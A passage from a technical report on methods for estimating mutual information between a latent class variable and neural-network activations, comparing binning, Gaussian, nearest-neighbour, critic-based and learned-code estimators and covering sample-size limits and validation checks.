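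The method also needs enough vectors per class. In 64 dimensions, a mean and a covariance matrix contain 2,144 separate numbers. With 64 or fewer vectors in a class, the determinant of the covariance matrix is zero and the entropy formula gives no finite value. With somewhat more vectors, the fitted distributions are too narrow in some directions, and the classes appear better separated than they are. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, or using one covariance matrix for all classes, makes the fit more stable.

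Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, relax the assumption of one cloud per class. Their algorithm, GMM-MI, fits a mixture of Gaussians, starting with one and adding more until the fit to held-out data stops improving. It then refits the mixture to resampled copies of the data, usually 100, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the information estimates. When one variable is a class with equally likely values, GMM-MI fits a separate mixture to each class, so it would easily fit the two clumps at −1 and +1.

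In tests with 200 to 20,000 samples from two correlated Gaussian variables, the average error of GMM-MI was well below the standard deviation it reported. Piras and colleagues then applied it to a network that compresses images of coloured shapes into six numbers. They measured the information between each number and each property of the image, such as the shape (four values) or the colour of the floor (ten values). Most of the six numbers carried information about a single property, while two mixed shape with scale. These tests used one activation at a time, with thousands of images for each value of each property. They give little evidence of how well the method would work on 64-dimensional vectors, where each additional Gaussian adds 2,144 numbers to fit.

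### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the density around a vector from the distance to a nearby neighbour, such as the third-nearest. A shorter distance means a higher density. The region within that distance is small where vectors are plentiful and large where they are sparse, so there is no need to choose a bin width.

One could estimate H(R) from the distances among all vectors, estimate H(R|Z) from the distances within each class, and subtract the second from the first. *Information Theory Filters for Wavelet Packet Coefficient Selection* does this to choose acoustic signals that distinguish types of corrosion. However, a vector's nearest neighbours in its own class are further away than its nearest neighbours among all vectors. The two estimates therefore average the density over regions of different sizes, and their errors may not cancel.

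The Kraskov estimator, which *Estimating Mutual Information* introduced, reduces this problem for two continuous variables X and Y. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Then count how many other points lie strictly within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate in nats is

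$$I(X;Y) \approx \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle$$

N is the number of pairs, and the angle brackets denote an average over all of them. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for the randomness of small counts. If X and Y are strongly dependent, points that are close in X tend to be close in Y too, so n_x and n_y are small and the estimate is high. If they are independent, the estimate was zero on average for every distribution tested numerically, which is an advantage over counting, though there is no proof that this always holds.

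The formula does not work when one variable is a class, because chain 5 has no nearest neighbour among the other chains. Ross adapted it to this case. For each vector, find its k-th nearest neighbour within its own class and note the distance. Then count the vectors of any class within that distance, including that neighbour but not the vector itself. Call this count m. The estimate in nats is

$$I(Z;R) \approx \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \langle \psi(N_z) \rangle - \langle \psi(m) \rangle$$

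where N_z is the number of vectors in the same class. Replacing ψ with a logarithm shows how it works. The four terms become the log of k/N_z divided by m/N, which is the share of the class's vectors in the neighbourhood divided by the share of all vectors there. This is an estimate of the density ratio at the start of this section. Both densities come from the same neighbourhood, so much of the error cancels.

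With 64 chains of 100 vectors each and k = 3, a vector whose three nearest neighbours all come from its own chain has m = 3 and contributes 6.0 bits, the full log2 64. If three vectors from other chains lie in the same neighbourhood, m is 6 and the vector contributes only 4.9 bits.

Ross found that k = 3 worked well and that the nearest-neighbour method was far more accurate than binning unless the experimenter happened to choose the best bin size. A larger k reduces random error but averages the density over a wider region, which blurs the differences between classes and usually lowers the estimate.

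A common Python implementation of the estimator, Debian's *_mutual_info.py*, replaces negative estimates with zero. When the true information is near zero, this removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so an average over many layers or random seeds is too high.

Duplicates are a more serious problem. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) reports that they make some neighbour distances zero and can cause significant bias unless the analyst handles them, for example by adding noise. A network produces exact duplicates whenever two inputs are identical up to the position under study. Resampling with replacement, the usual way to put error bars on a measurement, also creates duplicates and is therefore unsafe here. When Piras and colleagues repeatedly resampled a set of 200 points this way, the Kraskov estimates averaged about four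 times the true value.

Distances also depend on the scale of the activations, which does not affect mutual information. If one activation out of 64 is a thousand times larger than the others, it determines which points are near each other, and the estimate reflects little else. Standardizing the activations first helps, but no single scaling is right for every network. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020), which uses a related estimator for two equally likely labels, notes that the method is also limited in many dimensions, where the distances between points all become similar.

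### Neural critics

A critic is a network that takes a pair (r, z) and outputs a score f(r, z). Training raises the score of real pairs and lowers the score of mismatched ones, which researchers make by shuffling the labels. The critic's scores then yield a lower bound on the mutual information. The two best-known methods, MINE and InfoNCE, use different bounds.

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

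$$I(Z;R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(r,z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(r,z)}\big]$$

The first term is the average score of real pairs. The second is a penalty that prevents the critic from giving every pair a high score. The bound is exact when f equals the log of the density ratio, and adding a constant to f doesn't change the bound because the constant cancels.

McAllester and Stratos explain that the exponential causes trouble because extremely rare pairs can dominate the average of e^f, and a sample will usually miss them. If a kind of pair has probability 1/N, a sample of N pairs contains no example of it at least a quarter of the time.

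Even with a perfect critic, the estimate varies from batch to batch. Suppose R always identifies one of 64 equally likely chains. The correct score is log 64 for a matching pair and extremely low for any other, so e^f is 64 or almost 0. Among 256 shuffled pairs, about four match by chance. With exactly four matches, the average of e^f is 1, the penalty is zero, and the estimate is the correct 6 bits. With two matches the estimate is 7 bits, and with eight it is 5. About one batch in 56 has no matches, which makes the estimate far too large. With 4,096 chains, this happens in 94% of batches.

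Averaging many such estimates does not remove the error, because the log of a sample average is too low on average. MINE subtracts this log, so its estimate tends to lie above the bound and may exceed the true information. A larger batch reduces both the bias and the variance. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original proof that a manageable number of samples is enough, and correcting it makes the required number depend exponentially on the range of the scores. They also prove a sample-size limit for every estimator, which the next section covers.

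In Piras and colleagues' comparison, which used 200 samples of two variables, MINE had relatively high variance and took about a hundred times as long as GMM-MI.

InfoNCE, the training objective of a 2018 method called contrastive predictive coding, replaces the unstable penalty with a multiple-choice task. Take a batch of B real pairs. For each vector r_i, the critic scores all B values of Z in the batch, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that each one is the true partner. The estimate is log B minus the average cross-entropy of these guesses:

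$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{f(r_i,z_i)}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{f(r_i,z_j)}}\right]$$

The ceiling follows from this formula. The sum in the denominator includes the true partner's term, e^f(r_i, z_i), and the other terms are positive, so the denominator is at least 1/B of the numerator. The ratio is therefore at most B, and its log is at most log B. A batch of 256 can't give an estimate above 8 bits, however much information R contains.

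InfoNCE is a lower bound because its task is to guess the position of the true partner, and r_i limits how well that can be done. The position has log B bits of entropy. The vector r_i depends on it only through the partner's value of Z, so neither r_i nor the guesses made from it can carry more information about the position than R carries about Z. The task also limits every term to log B, so a few atypical pairs can't raise an InfoNCE estimate without limit, as they can with MINE. However, this limit makes InfoNCE underestimate the information when the true value is high.

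The ceiling can make the measured fraction of capacity too low. A batch of 256 limits the estimate to 8 bits. With 4,096 chains, log K is 12 bits, so even a perfect representation measures at most 8/12, or 67%. With 64 chains, log K is 6 bits, which is below the ceiling, but the estimate for a perfect representation still averages only about 5.8 bits. This is because about four other pairs in the batch have the same chain as the true partner, and the critic can't tell them apart.

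When Z has few values there is a better option, because it is easy to list them all. For each vector, we can average e^f over all K values of Z, weighted by their frequencies, and skip the shuffled sample altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(r,z) - \ln \sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{f(r,z')}\right]$$

This removes both the chance of missing a rare match and InfoNCE's ceiling, but the result is exactly the probe estimate, with class probabilities proportional to p(z)e^f. For the same critic, it is at least as high as the exact Donsker–Varadhan bound. So when Z is one of 64 chains, using a critic adds noise or a ceiling to the probe estimate. Critics are worth using when Z has too many possible values to list, as with an image or a paragraph of text.

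### Learned discrete codes

Binning fails on whole vectors because a fixed grid has far too many cells. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead trains a network to choose the cells. The paper examines how far ahead a language model plans, which requires estimating the mutual information between two large sets of activations rather than between activations and a label.

It uses a vector-quantized autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An encoder turns a set of activations into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A decoder then reconstructs the activations from that entry alone. Training mainly minimizes the reconstruction error, with extra terms that keep the entries different from one another and in regular use. After training, the entry's number serves as the code. The researchers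 count how often each pair of codes occurs together and apply the plug-in formula.

In a task of finding short paths through a graph, *Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits. The typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. Because the code is a function of the activations, its information is a lower bound on the information in the activations, apart from counting errors. The bound may not be close, because the encoder is trained to keep whatever varies most in the activations and may lose a small but reliable difference between classes.

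The study therefore tested the method on variables with known information. A takes one of 1,024 equally likely values. B equals A with probability p, and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 values at random. The true information is

$$I(A;B) = 10 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 1023$$

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before. This is 10 bits at p = 1 and almost exactly 4 bits at p = 0.5. The researchers then hid A and B in real activations from a small language model. Each value of A corresponded to a block of 84,480 numbers and each value of B to a vector of 768. The autoencoders received only these activations.

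The test had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each value had one set of activations. At the next, each value had 16 sets, from inputs that differed by a single token, and the researchers added noise during training. At the hardest level, the 16 inputs had nothing in common. At all three levels and for every codebook size, the codes put the settings of p in the right order. The results came closer to the true curve as the codebook grew.

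This is good evidence that the method can rank correctly, but not that it recovers the right number of bits. The study normalized the results separately for each codebook size, so a method that lost the same share of the information at every p would produce the same curves. A large loss is quite plausible at the hardest level, because the reconstruction objective doesn't lead the encoder to give 16 unrelated inputs the same code. If the encoder assigned them at random to 1,024 codes, only about 2 of the 10 bits would remain at p = 1, and the order would still be correct.

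*Internal Planning in Language Models* makes only relative claims about mutual information and warns against interpreting the absolute values. Its "normalized mutual information" is each result divided by the largest in the same experiment, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that the information reaches channel capacity.

The study argues for codes over probes partly because its version of usable information failed even the easiest test. That version scores predictions of the activations by squared error, so multiplying the activations by ten multiplies the score by a hundred. This problem does not affect a probe that predicts one of K classes, because class labels have no scale.

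For such a Z, a researcher could estimate the mutual information from pairs of codes and true classes, then divide by log K. This estimate has the counting bias described in the previous section, which here is roughly proportional to the number of classes times the number of codes. With 64 chains and 1,024 codes, the estimated information between independent variables would be about 0.46 bits with 100,000 samples and 0.05 bits with a million.

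### Choosing a method

With few classes and a moderate number of activations, the best methods are fitting one Gaussian per class and Ross's estimator. They fail for different reasons. The Gaussian fit can be wrong when the activations within a class are not close to Gaussian, while Ross's estimator relies on distances between activations and is sensitive to duplicates. If both agree with a well-calibrated probe on held-out data, the estimate is much more credible than one from any single method.

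| Method | Main assumption | Direction of error | When Z has few values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binning whole vectors | Many samples in each occupied cell | Low with wide bins, high with narrow ones | Good for one or two activations |
| Binning each dimension | Dimensions matter separately | Misses information held jointly | Useful for comparisons, not for a fraction |
| One Gaussian per class | Each class is a single Gaussian cloud | Either way; high with few vectors per class | Good, with a held-out check |
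| GMM-MI | A few Gaussians describe the data | Either way if the fit is poor | Good for single activations |
| Ross's nearest neighbours | Density is nearly constant in each neighbourhood | Usually low; high with duplicates | Designed for this case |
| MINE | The critic can learn the density ratio | Low with a weak critic, high and noisy with small batches | A probe is more stable |
| InfoNCE | As for MINE, with a large enough batch | Low, and never above log B | A probe has no such ceiling |
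| Learned codes | Reconstruction preserves what matters about Z | Low from compression, high from counting | Better for ranking than for bits |

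## Why high-dimensional activations are hard

Most of the examples so far involved one or two activations, and the task vectors had 64, but a layer of a large language model has thousands at each position. With 4,096 activations, a covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 free entries, or about 8.4 million. Fitting a separate Gaussian for each of 64 Markov chains would require estimating 537 million numbers, and a dataset of 100,000 activation vectors contains only 410 million.

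Even a linear probe has enough parameters to fit noise. For two classes, it has one weight per activation, or 4,096 weights. Requiring it to give a particular score to each of N vectors amounts to N linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If N is no larger than 4,096, these equations have a solution for almost any set of vectors, whatever the labels. With 4,000 vectors and labels chosen by coin toss, the probe therefore reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. Scaling up the weights then pushes the training cross-entropy towards zero and the estimate towards 1 bit, although the true information is zero. Random labels usually remain separable until there are about twice as many vectors as activations, or about 8,000. The estimate therefore has to come from held-out data.

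### The curse of dimensionality

Methods that estimate densities have a worse problem, because the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain this "curse of dimensionality" in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. Suppose each variable has a range of size A, and the smallest features of the density have size a. A grid that resolves these features has (A/a)^d cells in d dimensions, and an accurate estimate needs many more samples than cells. With ten cells per dimension, an estimate needs more than a thousand samples in three dimensions and more than ten billion in ten. Many traditional methods fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

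Binary activations have the same problem. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) applied the plug-in entropy formula to 1,000 random binary vectors. The estimate began to fall short of the true entropy at about 8 dimensions, where there are only 256 possible vectors, and stopped rising at log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. Once all 1,000 vectors are different, the formula gives each a probability of 1/1,000, so adding dimensions cannot raise the estimate.

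*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* proposes a warning sign for this situation called occupancy, which is the number of distinct activation patterns divided by the number of samples. When occupancy is close to 1, nearly every pattern occurs only once, and the plug-in estimate is as meaningless as it was with very narrow bins.

Nearest-neighbour methods don't divide the space into cells, but they do need near neighbours to be informative. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and 4,096 independent activations, each with variance 1. The first activation has mean −2 in one class and +2 in the other, and the rest have mean 0 in both. The first activation alone carries 0.91 bits about the class. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, the squared distances from one vector to the others average about 8,200, with a standard deviation of about 157. Belonging to different classes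 adds an average of only 16. The nearest neighbour is about 4% closer than a typical vector and is nearly as likely to come from the wrong class as from the right one. Ross's estimator with k = 3 would recover only about a quarter of the 0.91 bits.

### A limit on certifying large amounts of information

A better estimator can't remove the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit for every method that offers a particular kind of guarantee. Consider any rule that turns N samples of two variables into a number B. The rule is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound if the true mutual information is at least B with probability 99%, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos show that for N of at least 50, and for data from any distribution, such a rule satisfies

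$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 96%. Ten thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 23 nats, or 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 93 trillion samples.

The proof starts from the fact that I(X;Y) cannot exceed H(X). A certified lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a certified lower bound on entropy, and it is enough to show that no sample can certify a large entropy. (For continuous variables, the same argument applies to every way of binning them.)

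Given a variable with very large entropy, we can construct an imitation with much smaller entropy. The imitation keeps the probabilities of the kN² most likely values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. It has only 2kN² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + ln(2k).

The two variables differ only in their rare values, each of which has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). A sample of size N contains about N²/2 pairs, so, as in the birthday paradox calculation, the chance that any rare value occurs twice is at most about 1/(2k). When no rare value repeats, the two variables produce the same patterns of repeats with the same probabilities. If the symbols are arbitrary, this pattern is the only information about entropy in the sample. The rule must keep B below the impostor's entropy 99% of the time, and since it can't distinguish the two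 variables, it must give a similarly low B for the original. With k = 34, this happens at least 96% of the time, and ln 2k is 4.2, within the theorem's constant of 5.

### Why a latent variable with few values is easier

The theorem matters little for the latent variables in this report. The mutual information cannot exceed log K, and even with 50 samples the theorem's limit is 12.8 nats (18.5 bits), which is above log K for any K up to about 371,000.

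The theorem can also be avoided for larger K, because its proof assumes that the rule isn't given the entropy in advance. If a researcher picks each of K chains with equal probability, H(Z) is log K, and only H(Z|R) remains to be estimated. A lower bound on the information then requires an upper bound on H(Z|R), which a probe's expected cross-entropy provides.

McAllester and Stratos also point out that their limit does not apply to upper bounds on entropy from cross-entropy. They propose estimating both H(Z) and the conditional entropy this way and subtracting. In general, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because both estimates may be too high. When H(Z) is known exactly, only the estimate of the conditional entropy can be too high, so the difference is a lower bound.

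### A confidence interval for a held-out probe

The expected cross-entropy still has to be estimated from a finite test set. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error without assuming anything about the distribution of the activations. If N independent losses all lie in an interval of width w, their average falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most

$$e^{-2Nt^2/w^2}$$

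Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives a one-sided 95% margin:

$$t = w\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, because a probe can give the true class a probability arbitrarily close to zero. To limit it, mix the probe's predictions with a uniform guess, for example with weights of 99% and 1%. This raises the loss on any example by at most 0.015 bits. With nine classes, the smallest possible probability is then 0.01/9 = 0.0011 and the largest is 0.9911. The width w is the log of their ratio, log2 892 = 9.8 bits. With 10,000 test examples,

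$$t = 9.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{3.00}{20{,}000}} = 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

If the mixed predictions have a test cross-entropy of 1.2 bits, the estimate is 1.97 bits, or 62% of log2 9. With 95% confidence, the true information is at least 1.85 bits, or 58%. The difference of 0.12 bits is about 4% of log2 9.

| Classes | Width of the loss | Margin, 1,000 examples | Margin, 10,000 examples | Margin, 100,000 examples |
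| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9.8 bits | 0.38 bits (12%) | 0.12 bits (3.8%) | 0.04 bits (1.2%) |
| 64 | 12.6 bits | 0.49 bits (8.1%) | 0.15 bits (2.6%) | 0.05 bits (0.8%) |
| 4,096 | 18.6 bits | 0.72 bits (6.0%) | 0.23 bits (1.9%) | 0.07 bits (0.6%) |

The number of activations does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same for 4,096 activations as for one. The margin grows more slowly than log K, so for a fixed test set it is a smaller percentage of log K when there are more classes.

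The calculation requires independent test examples and a probe fixed before anyone looks at the test set, and both requirements are easy to violate. If several activation vectors come from the same sequence, N is the number of sequences. A researcher who tries 24 readouts on the same nine classes and reports the best should replace ln 20 with ln(24 × 20), which widens the margin from 0.12 to 0.17 bits.

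Hoeffding's margin is also usually wider than necessary, because it allows for the most variable losses possible. If the losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.025 bits with 10,000 examples. The approximation is less reliable when a few rare examples have very large losses.

The interval covers sampling error in the probe's score, but not the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. In the example above, the true information could be anywhere from 1.85 bits to the maximum of 3.17. A bad probe scored on a large test set gives a narrow interval around an estimate that is much too low. In 4,096 dimensions, the divergence is often larger than the sampling error, because learning a good probe takes far more data than scoring one.

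Without further assumptions, no similar interval can bound the information from above. If all the vectors in a sample are different, the data are consistent with a rule, possibly an intricate one, that determines the class from the vector. Ruling this out requires an assumption such as smoothness, meaning that similar vectors have similar class probabilities.

### Reducing the dimensions first

Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before estimating anything. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping the top 50 components of 4,096 activations reduces the covariance matrix from 8.4 million distinct entries to 1,275.

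By the data processing inequality, projecting R onto fewer components cannot add information about Z. The estimate of I(Z;R) can still rise, because a probe with fewer weights is easier to train and may gain more from reduced overfitting than it loses to the projection. An estimate from held-out data remains a lower bound on I(Z;R), so a researcher can choose the number of components on the validation set.

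Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, regardless of how much information they carry about Z, so keeping only the top components can discard the information being measured. Suppose Z is one of two equally likely classes and there are two activations. The first has the same normal distribution in both classes, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first principal component is the first activation. Keeping only that component preserves 99% of the variance but discards the second activation, which carries the full bit of information about Z.

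Rescaling each activation to the same variance fixes this example but not the general problem. If a hundred activations share one uninformative fluctuation and a single activation identifies the class, the shared fluctuation still dominates the first principal component.

Trained networks show the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that outputs two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy and one hard, from the same layer. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one, although the network used both.

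Another option is to use the labels to choose directions, such as those that best separate the class averages. K classes give at most K − 1 of these directions, so nine concepts need only eight. Unlike principal components, these directions can produce spurious mutual information if the researcher finds and tests them on the same vectors, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit random labels.

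### Estimators that rely on hidden structure

When the latent variable Z has a small number K of possible values, the probabilities of the K classes given the activations R contain all the information R has about Z. These probabilities sum to 1, so K − 1 numbers are enough to summarize what R reveals about Z, but the function that computes them is hard to find. Several recent estimators are designed to learn such summaries for pairs of high-dimensional variables, where a short summary may not exist.

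*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two variables have thousands of independent dimensions and share only one, compressing each variable separately to keep whatever varies most will probably lose the shared dimension. The paper's method, latent mutual information, therefore trains an encoder for each variable to produce eight numbers from which decoders must reconstruct both that variable and the other one. It trains the networks on half the data and applies the Kraskov estimator to the eight-number codes for the other half.

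One test of latent mutual information used Gaussian variables with up to 5,000 dimensions, of which one to nine carried the dependence. With 2,000 samples, the Kraskov estimator, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 dimensions, but latent mutual information remained stable up to 5,000. In another test, the variables shared 1 bit through a single dimension. The Kraskov estimator could not get within 0.1 bits of the true value once there were 13 dimensions, even with 10,000 samples. Latent mutual information never needed more than 4,000 samples to reach that accuracy for up to 50 dimensions. Its advantage disappeared when every dimension carried part of the dependence.

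The method can also fail when the average of one variable does not depend on the other, because its decoders minimize squared error and so learn to predict averages. For example, the earlier activation that is 0 in one class and +1 or −1 in the other averages 0 in both classes.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested how much such hidden structure can reduce the data needed. They generated two sets of ten hidden variables, with 4 bits of mutual information between the sets, and passed each set through a fixed random network with 500 outputs. An InfoNCE critic that compressed each 500-dimensional vector to 32 numbers recovered close to 4 bits from only 256 pairs, fewer pairs than dimensions.

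This worked because there were only ten hidden variables. With 100 hidden variables and the same 4 bits in total, the critic found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 hidden variables it failed. In a simplified Gaussian model, the calculated number of samples needed to detect any information grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden dimensions divided by the information. Spreading the same information over ten times as many dimensions therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

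Their most relevant test for the fraction of capacity was on pairs of handwritten digits, each image with 784 pixels. Both images in a pair showed the same digit but were otherwise unrelated, so they shared at most log2 10 = 3.32 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, or 94% of that maximum. For colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples when the estimator was trained from scratch. When it started from a pretrained image network, they quickly settled at about 3 bits for 10 classes and 4 bits for 100. The 4-bit estimate is well below log2 100 = 6.6 bits because many of the classes look alike.

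The procedure stops training when the critic's held-out score is highest, but reports the score on the *training* data at that point. In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, the training score was closer to the true value than the held-out score, which was too low. However, the training score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information, and they justify using it by assuming that the critic is nearly optimal. The held-out probe is safer when Z is a class and the aim is to show that R carries at least a certain amount of information about Z.

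A researcher can test whether the dependence is low-dimensional. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, train a critic whose encoders have more outputs than they should need, such as 64. They then compute the singular values of the covariance between the two encoders' outputs, which measure how strongly the outputs vary together in each direction. The effective number of shared dimensions is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. For example, four equal singular values and 60 zeros give 4. In tests with 500-dimensional observations, the formula recovered the right number from about a thousand samples. A common critic design, which scores pairs by multiplying the two encodings together, overestimated the number of dimensions.

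### A pretrained estimator

All these methods train a new network for each dataset. *ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) instead trains one transformer on a large collection of synthetic distributions. At test time, the transformer takes a few hundred to tens of thousands of samples from a new distribution as input, and its weights stay fixed.

ALICE does not predict the mutual information directly. Suppose we blend a pair (x, y) with random noise ε in proportion t, so that x becomes x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, and y likewise with its own noise. The velocity v is the best guess of the clean value minus the noise, given what remains visible. If X and Y are dependent, seeing y without noise improves the guess about x. The mutual information in nats is a weighted total of these improvements over all noise levels:

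$$I(X;Y) = \int_0^1 \frac{1-t}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|v_X(x_t,y_t) - v_X(x_t,y)\|^2 + \|v_Y(x_t,y_t) - v_Y(x,y_t)\|^2\Big]\,dt$$

If X and Y are independent, the clean value makes no difference and every term is zero.

On 40 test problems with 2 to 100 dimensions in total, ALICE had an average error of 0.092 nats with 1,000 samples. The best competing method, which detects only linear relationships, had an error of 0.195. With 10,000 samples, ALICE's error fell to 0.060, only slightly below the 0.065 of a diffusion-based estimator trained separately on each problem. On the seven problems with the most dimensions (50 or 100), ALICE's error with 1,000 samples was 0.153 nats. Because the tests stopped at 100 dimensions, they do not show that ALICE would work on 4,096 activations without first reducing the number of dimensions.

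One of its applications has the same form as the problem in this report, with a dose as Z and a cell's response as R. Researchers had exposed each of 15,632 cells to one of 11 concentrations of TNF-α, a molecule that triggers inflammation, and measured the amount of the protein NF-κB in its nucleus every three minutes for two hours. For each dose, Franzese and colleagues estimated the divergence of its responses from those of all doses combined by comparing ALICE's output for samples with true labels and with shuffled labels. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the capacity.

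The best single measurement had a capacity of about 1.2 bits, and the sequence of measurements about 1.3. Both are true capacities, maximized over the frequencies of the doses. Dividing them by log2 11 = 3.46 bits gives 35% and 38%. A capacity of 1.2 bits equals that of a noiseless channel with 2.3 inputs, so a single measurement does little more than separate low doses from high ones. From one measurement, an observer could tell apart two doses of 0.5 nanograms per millilitre or more only 56% of the time on average, against 50% by guessing. The whole sequence raised this to 67%.

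### Treating the dimensions as independent

Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to assume that once Z is fixed, the dimensions of R vary independently. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, do this for recordings of up to 11,523 nerve cells in the visual cortex of mice. The animals saw one of 32 images, so the maximum was 5 bits, and each cell counted as either active or silent. Without assumptions, a researcher would need the probability of each of 2^11,523 patterns for every image. With independence, one firing probability per cell and image is enough, or about 369,000 in total:

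$$p(r|z) = \prod_i p(r_i|z)$$

This formula makes p(r|z) easy to compute for any pattern. They drew 10,000 random patterns from the fitted model and averaged log[p(r|z)/p(r)]. They repeated the calculation on smaller subsets of the recordings and extrapolated to unlimited data.

For natural images, 71 cells were enough to halve the uncertainty about the image, and 513 brought the information within 1% of 5 bits. A separate recording of responses to striped patterns gave similar numbers, 63 and 613. In all the recordings, the remaining uncertainty fell roughly exponentially as the number of cells increased.

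These figures measure the information in the fitted model, which can differ greatly from the information in the real cells. If 100 activations are exact copies of the one from the earlier Gaussian example, with means −1 and +1 and variance 1, the true information is still 0.49 bits. The independent model treats the copies as 100 separate measurements whose noise averages out, so it gives almost exactly 1 bit. The model can also underestimate the information. It gives 0 bits instead of 1 for the earlier pair of activations whose signs match in one class and differ in the other.

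Li and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the correlations between cells in the data with those the model predicts. The match was good for mice viewing striped patterns, weaker for natural images, and poor for 53 cells in a salamander's retina, where the model did not reproduce the strong correlations between cells.

Scoring the model as a probe on held-out responses is a more direct test. It would detect the 100 copies, because the model's log-odds are 100 times too large and its held-out estimate is about −23 bits. Activations in an artificial network often share fluctuations, so this check is essential before applying the method to them.

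### Checking an estimate

No theorem covers most of these methods in 4,096 dimensions, so a researcher has to test the whole procedure on the data at hand.

1. Shuffle the labels. Assign the values of Z to the activation vectors at random, keeping vectors from the same sequence together, and rerun everything, including the choice of components and the probe's settings. The true information is now zero. A held-out probe should score zero or slightly less on average, and a clearly positive score points to bias or to test data leaking into training. If the real estimate exceeds all of 19 shuffled ones, the chance of this happening without any real dependence is at most 1 in 20. Passing this test does not make the estimate accurate, since a method that always returned zero would pass too.

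2. Increase the sample size. Run the procedure on a tenth of the data, then a fifth, a half and all of it. If a held-out score is still rising at the end, the probe needs more training data and the true information is probably higher. If a plug-in estimate is still falling, it is probably too high. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into one to ten equal parts and extrapolate to unlimited data, as in the correction for confusion matrices. If the estimates do not lie close to a line, they report that the estimation has failed.

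3. Use data with known information. Gowri and colleagues generated pairs of correlated binary labels and replaced each label with a random image of a handwritten 0 or 1. The images identify the labels almost perfectly, so the pairs of images have almost exactly the information of the labels. For a latent variable with K classes, a similar test keeps the real activation vectors and replaces a known share of the labels with random wrong ones. If the vectors identify 64 equally likely classes perfectly and half the labels are wrong, the information is 6 − 1 − ½ log2 63 = 2.01 bits. If the vectors don't identify the classes perfectly, the researcher can generate artificial clouds with the same number of dimensions and samples.

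4. Add noise to the activations. Noise that is independent of Z can only reduce the information, so an estimate that rises as the noise increases must be wrong somewhere. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, describe tests of this kind as useful for real data, where nobody knows the true value.

5. Compare estimators that work in different ways. Foresti and colleagues found that no type of estimator was best on every problem. Nearest-neighbour methods beat critics such as MINE in low dimensions but were too expensive to run on raw images. On compact features from a trained image network, the Kraskov estimator was extremely effective. Diffusion-based methods coped best with high information but tended to overestimate it when samples were few. If a nearest-neighbour estimate lies below the 95% limit from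 a held-out probe, it is almost certainly too low. If it lies above, either the probe has missed something or the nearest-neighbour estimate is too high, and a stronger probe or the test with known information can help to show which.

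## Why exact information barely moves in a deterministic network

A perfect estimator of I(Z;R) would have none of the sampling errors described so far. For many networks, though, it would return the same value at every layer and every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), including the untrained network.

### The invertibility argument

The earlier point about BERT, that its vectors contain as much about parts of speech as the sentence does, applies to any deterministic network that keeps its inputs distinct:

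1. The weights are fixed, so R = f(X).
2. The function f gives different activations to any two different inputs that can occur.
3. Someone who knows the weights could therefore work back from R to X, at least in principle, so X is also a function of R.
4. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;R) is at most I(Z;X), and because X is also a function of R, I(Z;X) is at most I(Z;R).

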